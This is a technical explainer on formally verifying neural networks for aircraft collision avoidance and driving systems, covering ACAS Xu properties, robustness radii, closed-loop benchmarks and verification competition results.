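ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones, part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's ACAS X family. It measures the position and speed of a nearby aircraft, called the intruder, and advises the drone, called the ownship, whether to turn. One design looks up the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes, as Katz and colleagues explain. Those prototype networks have been a standard test for verifiers since 2017.

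### Forty-five small networks

The advice depends on seven quantities. Two of them determine which of 45 networks is used: the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine values between 0 and 100 seconds. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers.

The other five quantities are the inputs to the chosen network:

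- the distance to the intruder
- the angle to the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading
- the intruder's heading, also relative to the ownship's
- the ownship's speed
- the intruder's speed

The network scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Weak turns are made at 1.5 degrees per second and strong turns at 3 degrees per second. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

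Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which can't cover every possible input.

### Properties of a whole situation

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, now the standard set. They involve no norm and no reference input. Each one fixes a range for every input, and the ranges together describe a type of encounter. Two examples:

- *Property 1*: if the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at 60 feet per second or less, and the ownship is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500.
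- *Property 3*: if the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the ownship, "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. The ownship's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960.

Neither property fully determines the advice. Property 1 limits only one score, so a network could satisfy it and still recommend a needless turn if another score were lower. Property 3 rules out doing nothing, but it permits a turn in either direction.

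A requirement may also be wrong for some networks. Katz and colleagues didn't test property 3 on the three networks used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft are at least 60 seconds from losing vertical separation. With that much time left, "clear of conflict" may be good advice even when the intruder is straight ahead.

### Local robustness around one encounter

Katz and colleagues also tested one of the networks for local robustness, which does require a norm and a reference encounter. They used five arbitrary inputs and L-infinity radii of 0.01, 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1.

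| Input | Largest radius proved | Smallest radius with a counterexample | Time for all five radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 1,064 s |
| 2 | 0.1 | none | about 7,400 s |
| 3 | 0.1 | none | 1,452 s |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 2,810 s |
| 5 | 0.1 | none | 20,462 s |

The running time depended heavily on the radius. For input 5, the proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1.

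### What a radius of 0.01 means in feet and degrees

These radii make sense only for normalised inputs, since in the original units 0.1 would be about an inch of distance but 5.7 degrees of angle. The table converts two of the radii to the original units, assuming that normalisation divides each input by the width of its range. The ranges come from property 7, which covers nearly every encounter.

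| Input | Range | Radius 0.01 | Radius 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0 to 60,760 ft | 608 ft | 3,038 ft |
| Angle to intruder | -180° to 180° | 3.6° | 18° |
| Intruder's heading | -180° to 180° | 3.6° | 18° |
| Ownship's speed | 100 to 1,200 ft/s | 11 ft/s | 55 ft/s |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 12 ft/s | 60 ft/s |

A perturbation of radius 0.05 can change an intruder's distance from 5,000 feet to anywhere between about 2,000 and 8,000 feet, and its heading by up to 18 degrees. A good system might well change its advice somewhere in that region, so the counterexamples for inputs 1 and 4 are not necessarily errors. An engineer would have to compare them with the lookup table to tell whether they are.

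Even 0.01 is hard to justify as a radius for every input. It allows the distance to change by 608 feet and the angle by 3.6 degrees. For an intruder 1,500 feet away, 608 feet is 41% of the distance, while 3.6 degrees moves the intruder sideways by only 94 feet. At 60,000 feet, the same change in distance is 1%, but the same change in angle moves the intruder by about 3,800 feet. The radius allows each input to change in proportion to the width of its range, regardless of how accurately the aircraft measures that input.

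### A separate radius for each input

A better perturbation set would be based on the sensors' accuracy. Suppose the distance is accurate to within 50 feet, both angles to within 1 degree, the ownship's speed to within 5 feet per second and the intruder's to within 20. These five limits define a box with unequal sides, which becomes an L-infinity ball when each input is divided by its limit.

A single normalised radius would have to be 0.0167 to cover the same errors, because the error in the intruder's speed requires a radius that large. It would also allow errors of 1,013 feet in distance and 6 degrees in each angle. The resulting box has about 2,700 times the volume of the sensor-based box, so a verifier could easily find a counterexample that no combination of sensor errors would produce.

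The box still lets all five measurements be at their worst simultaneously. A weighted L1 limit restricts the combined error instead. If Δ stands for the error in each measurement, in feet, degrees or feet per second, the limit is

|Δdistance|/50 + |Δangle|/1 + |Δheading|/1 + |Δown speed|/5 + |Δintruder speed|/20 ≤ B.

With B = 1, one measurement can reach its limit only if the other four are exact. With B = 2.5, all five can be off by half their limits, and with B = 5 the set contains the whole box. An L1 bound suits independent errors that are rarely large at the same time, but it is a poor model of a faulty radar that distorts the intruder's measured distance, angle and speed at once.

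### DeepSafe: regions taken from data

In *DeepSafe*, Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) derived both the reference points and the radii from data. They took 2,662,704 inputs with known advisories for one ACAS Xu network and split them into clusters until all the inputs in each cluster had the same correct advisory. Each cluster's centre was a reference point, and the radius was the average distance of the cluster's members from that centre. They then used Reluplex to check whether the network could give a different advisory anywhere within that radius.

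The distance changed between the two steps. Gopinath and colleagues used L2 to form the clusters, but Reluplex handles only piecewise linear constraints and therefore can't represent an L2 ball. They gave it an L1 ball of the same radius instead. This ball lies inside the L2 ball because the L1 size of a change is never smaller than its L2 size. (The paper prints that inequality backwards, but its conclusion is right.)

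Every counterexample in the L1 ball is therefore also in the original region. But a proof for the L1 ball covers only a small part of that region, since with five inputs the L1 ball has about 5% of the volume of the L2 ball.

Gopinath and colleagues checked the 40 densest clusters, with a 12-hour limit for each. Reluplex proved 18 safe against every wrong advisory, ruled out some wrong advisories for nine others before time ran out, reached no conclusion for three, and found counterexamples for six. The paper does not account for the remaining four clusters.

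The network's developers then helped judge the six clusters with counterexamples. They considered a counterexample more likely to be a real error if its heading and both speeds matched those of nearby inputs with correct advice. Gopinath and colleagues repeated the search with these three inputs fixed, first at the cluster's centre and then at the combination most common in the cluster. Four of the six clusters still had counterexamples. In one, the network advised a strong left turn where the correct advice was a strong right. The developers accepted that these were errors but regarded them as borderline cases of little importance.

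### From days to minutes

In 2017 Katz and colleagues tested 171 combinations of a property and a network. Reluplex proved 130, refuted 36 and timed out on five. The settled cases took about ten days of computing in total. Property 1 took 394,517 seconds of that across 41 networks and accounted for four of the five timeouts.

A year later, Wang and colleagues reported that Neurify needed 459 seconds for property 1, the property that had taken longest, compared with more than 443,560 seconds for Reluplex. Neurify was nearly 1,000 times faster.

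In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Each case had a limit of 116 seconds, so the whole set could take at most six hours. The machines also differed from those used in 2017, so the comparison reflects hardware as well as better algorithms.

Running properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each gives 186 cases. If the organisers chose the cases that way, they included 15 that Katz and colleagues had left out, among them property 3 on the three networks described above. In that case, some of the 47 counterexamples may violate requirements that Katz and colleagues never meant to impose.

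The networks were still in the main track in 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues. With about 13,000 parameters each, they are among the smallest there. The Relusplitter benchmark of rewritten networks also includes some with five inputs and 13,000 parameters, presumably altered versions of these. Several tools solved every case in the original benchmark in 2025, so it is now more useful for catching wrong answers than for ranking the best tools.

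### What a refuted property means for safety

Counterexamples can differ greatly in how serious they are, as two of the original properties show. Property 2 describes the same distant, slow intruder as property 1 and requires that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score. Reluplex found counterexamples to it in 35 of the 36 networks tested. Katz and colleagues later judged this behaviour acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. If the drone is already turning, a network may recommend that it keep turning even though the intruder is more than nine nautical miles away. The turn is unnecessary, but it doesn't put the aircraft on a collision course.

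Property 8 concerns a drone that has just received "weak left" and is 100 seconds from losing vertical separation. The network should either repeat that advice or give "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input where the network did neither and its advice differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

The property was reconsidered after the first result, and the network was corrected after the second. In both cases, someone who knew the system had to examine the counterexample to determine whether the property or the network was wrong.

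### Why correct advice may not keep aircraft apart

A property of one network covers a single advisory. In flight, each advisory changes the ownship's path, which changes the next inputs, and it also determines which network runs next.

Suppose the networks alternate between strong left and strong right every second while an intruder approaches head-on. Each advisory satisfies property 3 because it isn't "clear of conflict", but the turns cancel out and the drone flies almost straight at the intruder. To rule this out, a verifier has to analyse the closed loop of the networks and the equations of motion.

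Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a competition for tools that do this. One benchmark uses VerticalCAS, a related system that advises climbs and descents and has nine networks, one for each previous advisory. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a version with four inputs, in which each network is trained on a grid of 4,053,465 points. Each network in the competition's version has 100 ReLUs and only three inputs, because the intruder flies level.

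The benchmark begins with the ownship 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and descending towards it. The aircraft will lose their horizontal separation in 25 seconds. Every second, a network issues an advisory and the pilot responds with one of up to three accelerations. The vertical gap must stay above 100 feet at each of the next ten seconds.

A closed-loop tool starts with the range of possible altitudes and computes bounds on the network's scores to find the advisory. It then calculates where the aircraft could be one second later and switches to the network for that advisory. CROWN-Reach, which extends alpha-beta-CROWN to closed loops, also checks at every step that only one advisory is possible.

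The property is meant to hold for every choice the pilot could make. To simplify the problem, the tools instead fixed the response in advance, either to the middle acceleration or to the one that brings the aircraft closest at each step. These are the 2026 results:

| Initial descent | Middle response | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | proved | proved |
| 22.5 ft/s | proved | counterexample |
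| 25.5 ft/s | counterexample | counterexample |
| 28.5 ft/s | counterexample | counterexample |

CORA and CROWN-Reach returned the same verdicts on all eight cases, and JuliaReach matched them on the four with the middle response. Every run took less than half a second. The 2025 competition used the same benchmarks, and Sasaki and colleagues report that the returning tools' verdicts were essentially unchanged.

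The counterexamples in the last two rows are not evidence about the quality of the networks, because no advice could have satisfied the property. The strongest acceleration the benchmark allows is a third of gravity, or 10.7 feet per second squared. Suppose the ownship starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 25.5 feet per second, and immediately accelerates upward at that maximum rate. After one second, the gap is 108.9 feet and the descent has slowed to 14.8 feet per second. After two seconds, the gap is 99.5 feet, which violates the property. Starting with a descent of 28.5 feet per second makes the gap even smaller.

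At 22.5 feet per second, the outcome depends on the pilot's response. If the network advises a climb at once, the benchmark's equations give a smallest gap of 102.8 feet when the pilot responds with the middle acceleration and 97.7 feet with the weakest. The property as originally written covers every response, so it is false at this speed, even though the table contains a proof of it.

The proofs at 19.5 feet per second are also limited. Choosing the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest each second may not produce the worst sequence overall, because a different early response could lead to different advice later. The test also ends 15 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. Sasaki and colleagues define a near mid-air collision as separation of less than 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. A counterexample in the first ten seconds therefore isn't yet such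 a collision, and a proof doesn't rule one out later. To rule one out, a tool would have to follow every possible response until the aircraft had passed each other.

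## Driving systems

Most driving networks take a camera frame as input, so they have thousands of inputs, while the aircraft networks had five or fewer. Verifying them presents the same difficulties as verifying other image networks. It is also harder to say what a wrong output means, because the car keeps moving and the next frame arrives a fraction of a second later.

### Steering from a camera frame

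Wang and colleagues used Neurify to check a steering network modelled on NVIDIA's DAVE-2, which turns a camera frame into a steering angle. Their network has 10,276 ReLUs, more than twice as many as their largest digit network. It has 30,000 inputs, enough for a colour image of 100 by 100 pixels. They used 101,396 training samples from Udacity's self-driving challenge.

The property required the steering angle to stay within 30 degrees of the original. Wang and colleagues picked ten frames at random and gave Neurify up to an hour for each property. The L-infinity radii are evidently in units of pixel value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

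| L-infinity radius | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 5 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Even at a radius of 1, Neurify could prove the network safe or find a counterexample for only half the frames. At 8, the usual radius for CIFAR-10, it found a counterexample for every frame.

Ten frames are too few to estimate percentages precisely. If five of ten random frames pass, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is 19% to 81%. Even though all ten frames had counterexamples at radius 8, up to 31% of all frames could plausibly have none.

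The tolerance of 30 degrees is wide. If it refers to the steering wheel, and the front wheels turn one degree for every 15 degrees the steering wheel turns, an error of 30 degrees turns the front wheels by 2 degrees. A car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres would then follow a circle with a radius of about 80 metres. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), it would drift 2.5 metres sideways within a second, enough to leave its lane. If the angle is instead that of the front wheels, 30 degrees is close to the tightest turn an ordinary car can make. The proofs therefore rule out only very large errors, and the errors in the counterexamples are serious if they last.

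### L1 changes to the same frames

Neurify also checked L1 properties on this car network. Of 220 cases in total, it proved 80, found counterexamples for 82 and left 58 undecided. The L-infinity, brightness and contrast tests account for 150 of these cases. The other 70, which must include the L1 tests, consist of 36 proofs, 18 counterexamples and 16 undecided cases.

About half of those 70 L1 cases ended in a proof, compared with 6 of the 50 L-infinity cases. These results depend on the radii, so they don't show that the network is more robust to L1 changes. An L-infinity radius of 1 allows all 30,000 values to move by one step each, a total of 30,000 steps. An L1 radius of 765 is just enough to turn a single pixel from black to white in all three colours. Spreading that change evenly over the frame would move each value by about a fortieth of a step.

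### Brightness and contrast

The brightness test adds or subtracts the same amount from every value in the frame, and the contrast test multiplies every value by the same factor. Both allow much larger changes than the L-infinity test, but the values can't change independently.

| Change allowed | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 10 steps | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness, up to 70 steps | 3 | 3 | 4 |
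| Brightness, up to 100 steps | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Contrast, factor from 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Contrast, factor from 0.99 to 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast, factor from 1 to 2.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

At ten steps, all ten frames passed the brightness test and failed the L-infinity test. An engineer worried about passing clouds would conclude that the network is robust on these frames, while one worried about an attacker who can alter every pixel would conclude that it is not.

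The paper's formula for brightness, X - ε ≤ X' ≤ X + ε, looks the same as the formula for an L-infinity ball. The opposite results make sense only if all the pixel values shift together, as the paper's text implies. Neurify checks such a property by halving the ranges of all the pixels simultaneously, so a shift of -10 to 10 becomes -10 to 0 and 0 to 10. After enough halvings, the pieces are small boxes along the line of brightness changes, and Neurify never has to cover the rest of the large box. A wider range of brightness needs more pieces, which may be why Neurify ran out of time on some frames.

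The contrast formula does not cap pixel values. A factor of 2.5 raises any value above 102 past 255, so some counterexamples at that setting may not be valid images unless the program clips the result.

### Traffic signs

The verification competition includes three networks that classify German road signs into 43 types. They are binarized, like the networks that Kim and Luedtke studied, which makes them small and fast enough for limited hardware in a car. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan, who designed the benchmark, chose three test images and five L-infinity radii (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15) for each network, which makes 45 properties in total.

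*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that alpha-beta-CROWN found counterexamples to 43 of the properties and proved none. At least seven of the nine properties at radius 1 must therefore have been false. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues reported 36 counterexamples for the same tool, 22 for Vibecheck and one for PyRAT, and again no tool proved any property.

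Binarized units cause part of the difficulty. Each one outputs -1 or 1 depending on the sign of its input, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gives an ordinary gradient attack no direction to move in. Binarized units are also harder to bound tightly. The error from relaxing an unstable ReLU shrinks as its input range narrows, but a binarized unit whose input can change sign leaves a gap of 2 however narrow the range is.

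The number of counterexamples could have fallen from 43 to 36 because the images were different or because the organisers introduced a stricter check in 2026. Rounding can flip a binarized unit whose input is close to zero, which may change the final scores by far more than the 0.0001 that the check allows.

These networks also lose accuracy when there is no attacker. The designers tested two of them on foreign traffic signs, using only sign types that also occur in the German set.

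| Network's input | German signs | Belgian signs | Chinese signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 pixels | 96.45% | 88.17% | 81.50% |
| 48 × 48 pixels | 95.28% | 87.78% | 83.90% |

The larger network misclassifies 3.55% of German signs and 18.5% of Chinese ones. No small norm-bounded set around a German test image would include a Chinese sign, so even proofs covering every German test image would not reveal the higher error rate on Chinese signs.

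### Finding objects in a frame

A detector has to locate objects as well as name them. The competition's YOLO benchmark uses a version of the detector YOLOv2 with a much smaller internal network. It takes an image of 52 by 52 pixels, divides it into a grid of 13 by 13 cells, and proposes five boxes per cell, or 845 boxes. For each box it outputs 25 numbers, which give the box's position, a confidence score and the class.

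The property holds if, for every allowed perturbation, at least one box still predicts the same object with a confidence above a set threshold. It need not be the same box each time. For example, if two boxes cover a car and the threshold is 0.5, some perturbations may lower the first box's confidence to 0.3 while others lower the second's to 0.4. The property still holds if at least one of the two stays above 0.5 under every perturbation. A verifier that bounds each box separately could not prove this, because both lower bounds are below 0.5.

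In 2026 alpha-beta-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 properties, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT proved 64 each, and PyRAT proved 50. SuperSimple, the baseline without splitting, proved eight. No tool found a counterexample. The network's designers had trained it on attacked images, which probably made the properties easier to prove.

The property covers missed objects but not false detections. A detector could satisfy it and still report a pedestrian on an empty road, which might make a car brake hard in front of a lorry. The images are also far smaller than those a car's camera records, so a distant pedestrian might fill only a pixel or two.

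A related benchmark, CCTSDB-YOLO, was much easier. Four tools settled all 39 properties, proving 11 and finding counterexamples to 28. Its networks have about 100,000 parameters, but the properties let only two inputs vary, so a verifier can cut the input region into small pieces with little computation.

### Testing with light, dirt and weather

Wang and colleagues open their paper with a fatal crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. Around the same time, members of the Neurify team helped develop two testing tools to find failures like this one, which occur without anyone tampering with the image.

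*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) compares several networks trained for the same task. Starting from a real frame, it follows gradients to change the image until one network disagrees with the others, for example by steering left where they steer right. It also favours changes that activate units no earlier test had activated. The tester limits the changes to a realistic type:

- The whole image becomes lighter or darker.
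- A single rectangle covers part of the view, as if something blocked the camera.
- Several small black rectangles appear, like dirt on the lens.

*DeepXplore* doesn't need the correct steering angle for an altered image, because it treats disagreement between networks as a sign of an error. It can't detect an error that all the networks make. On three variants of the DAVE network and on models for other tasks, it found thousands of wrong outputs, including one that would steer a car into a guard rail.

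*DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2018) tests one network at a time. It adds rain, fog or blur to a frame, changes its brightness or contrast, or shifts, scales, shears or rotates it. A human driver would steer much the same way in light rain, so the network should too. The tool reports an error when

(θ - θ')² > λ × MSE,

where θ is the human driver's angle, θ' is the network's angle for the altered frame, MSE is the network's average squared error on unaltered frames, and λ is a tolerance that the tester chooses. With an MSE of 0.01 square radians and λ = 5, for instance, the angle may be off by up to 0.22 radians, or 13 degrees.

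The threshold is looser for less accurate networks, which avoids reporting ordinary inaccuracy as a failure but also lets a poor network make larger errors undetected. Some reported failures may be false alarms, because a large rotation or sideways shift of the image can change the correct steering angle. *DeepTest* found thousands of errors in three of the best networks from the Udacity challenge, and retraining on the altered images reduced them.

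Both tools are attacks, so they can't prove a network safe, but they cover conditions such as rain that nobody has described with a simple norm. Neurify's brightness test lies between the two approaches, because it makes a realistic change controlled by a single number and checks every value of that number.

### Generating the image from a few numbers

Rain and traffic can't be adjusted with a single number, but an image generator can control them with a few. In the competition's cGAN benchmark, the generator takes the desired distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a camera image. A second network estimates the distance from that image. The verifier treats the generator and the second network as one network with five inputs, although the image between them has 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels.

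The property limits each of the five inputs to a small range. The estimated distance must then stay within a range that has the same centre as the desired distance's range but is slightly wider. For example, if the desired distance runs from 19 to 21 metres, the estimate might have to lie between 18.5 and 21.5 metres. An estimate of 18.5 metres for a vehicle 21 metres away would satisfy the property, so the largest permitted error is 2.5 metres, even though the estimate's range extends only 0.5 metres further at each end.

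The 2026 results were as follows.

| Tool | Proved | Counterexample | Settled, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Vibecheck | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| PyRAT | 8 | 11 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 12 | 16 |

The networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, so the problem was probably manageable largely because there were few inputs. Each counterexample has to be examined to see whether the generator placed the vehicle at the wrong distance or the other network gave a wrong output for a correct image. Only the second fault would matter in a real car. As with the generated digits described earlier, a proof covers only scenes the generator can produce.

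Another benchmark, LinearizeNN, uses the same arrangement for steering. Its network keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway, which is close to keeping a car in its lane. The inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that control the scenery, and the output is the steering command. The property requires the command to stay within a fixed band around a linear function of the inputs:

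A x + b + lower error ≤ y ≤ A x + b + upper error.

Nine tools settled all 60 properties, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. Once someone has proved such a band for every part of the input region, they can replace the generator and the controller with linear functions plus a bounded error. A closed-loop tool can then follow the vehicle over time without analysing a camera image at every step.

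### Stickers on signs and roads

An attacker usually can't alter the pixels inside a car's computer, but can put a sticker on a road sign. In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues stuck black and white rectangles on a stop sign, which made a classifier classify it as a speed limit sign in 84.8% of the video frames they took from a moving car.

A sticker exceeds any small L-infinity bound. One that covers 10 by 10 pixels of a DAVE frame can change 300 values by up to 255 steps each, so the L-infinity radius would have to be 255, which allows any image. The L1 radius would also have to be large, because the total change can reach 300 × 255, or 76,500 steps, even though the sticker changes only 1% of the values.

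An L1 ball of that radius is too large to be useful because it also contains every image in which each of the 30,000 values changes by at most two steps, a total change of at most 60,000. Neurify found counterexamples at an L-infinity radius of 2 for two of its ten frames, so the L1 property is false for those two frames whether or not stickers can cause errors.

A better perturbation set fixes every pixel outside the sticker and lets the pixels under it take any value from 0 to 255. For a 10-by-10 sticker in a color image, this set is a box with 300 free inputs, which existing verifiers accept. Each position of the sticker needs a separate property, and a 100-by-100 frame has 8,281 possible positions. The sticker also grows and changes shape in the image as the car approaches, so covering one real sticker takes many more sets.

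### From a wrong frame to a collision

One wrong steering angle may do little harm. In the earlier example, an error of 30 degrees at the steering wheel put the car on a circle with a radius of 80 metres. If the camera takes 30 frames per second and only one frame is wrong, the car travels 0.67 metres on that circle and turns by about half a degree. Without correction, it would be about 17 centimetres off course a second later, but the following frames would normally steer it back. Real steering also takes time to respond, which reduces the effect further.

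Errors from independent noise tend to cancel over successive frames, but a sticker or a low sun stays in view and can cause the same error repeatedly. If the network gives the same wrong answer for a full second, the car drifts 2.5 metres. Testing single frames can't distinguish these cases, so it can't show how many of Neurify's counterexamples would lead to a crash.

Closed-loop verification addresses this directly. The ARCH competition, which also includes the VerticalCAS benchmark from the previous section, has a cruise-control problem in which a lead car suddenly brakes. The lead car starts at least 79 metres ahead, travelling at 32 metres per second, and decelerates at 2 metres per second squared. A network sets the following car's acceleration ten times a second. For five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds.

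This is an easy test of braking. If the following car holds its speed at 30.2 metres per second, the highest starting speed allowed, it travels 151 metres in five seconds. The lead car travels at least 135 metres in that time, so the gap is still at least 63 metres, while the property requires only 52.3. A proof therefore rules out a network that speeds up at the wrong moment, but not one that never brakes. A longer test, or one that starts with a smaller gap, would be more informative.

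The network in this problem also receives the exact distance and speeds, without a camera. An engineer could model perception error by letting the measured distance differ from the true one by up to a fixed amount at every step, which is an L-infinity perturbation of a single input. That amount could come from a proof like those in the cGAN benchmark, for example the 2.5 metres above.

But such a proof would have to hold for every scene the car might meet, and each cGAN property covers only a small region. Covering distances from 5 to 105 metres in ranges of 2 metres takes 50 regions. If each of the four scenery numbers is also split into ten ranges, the total is 500,000 regions. The competition allowed an average of about 17 minutes per property, so checking them all one after another could take up to 16 years. In the benchmark, 12 of the 21 regions contained a counterexample.
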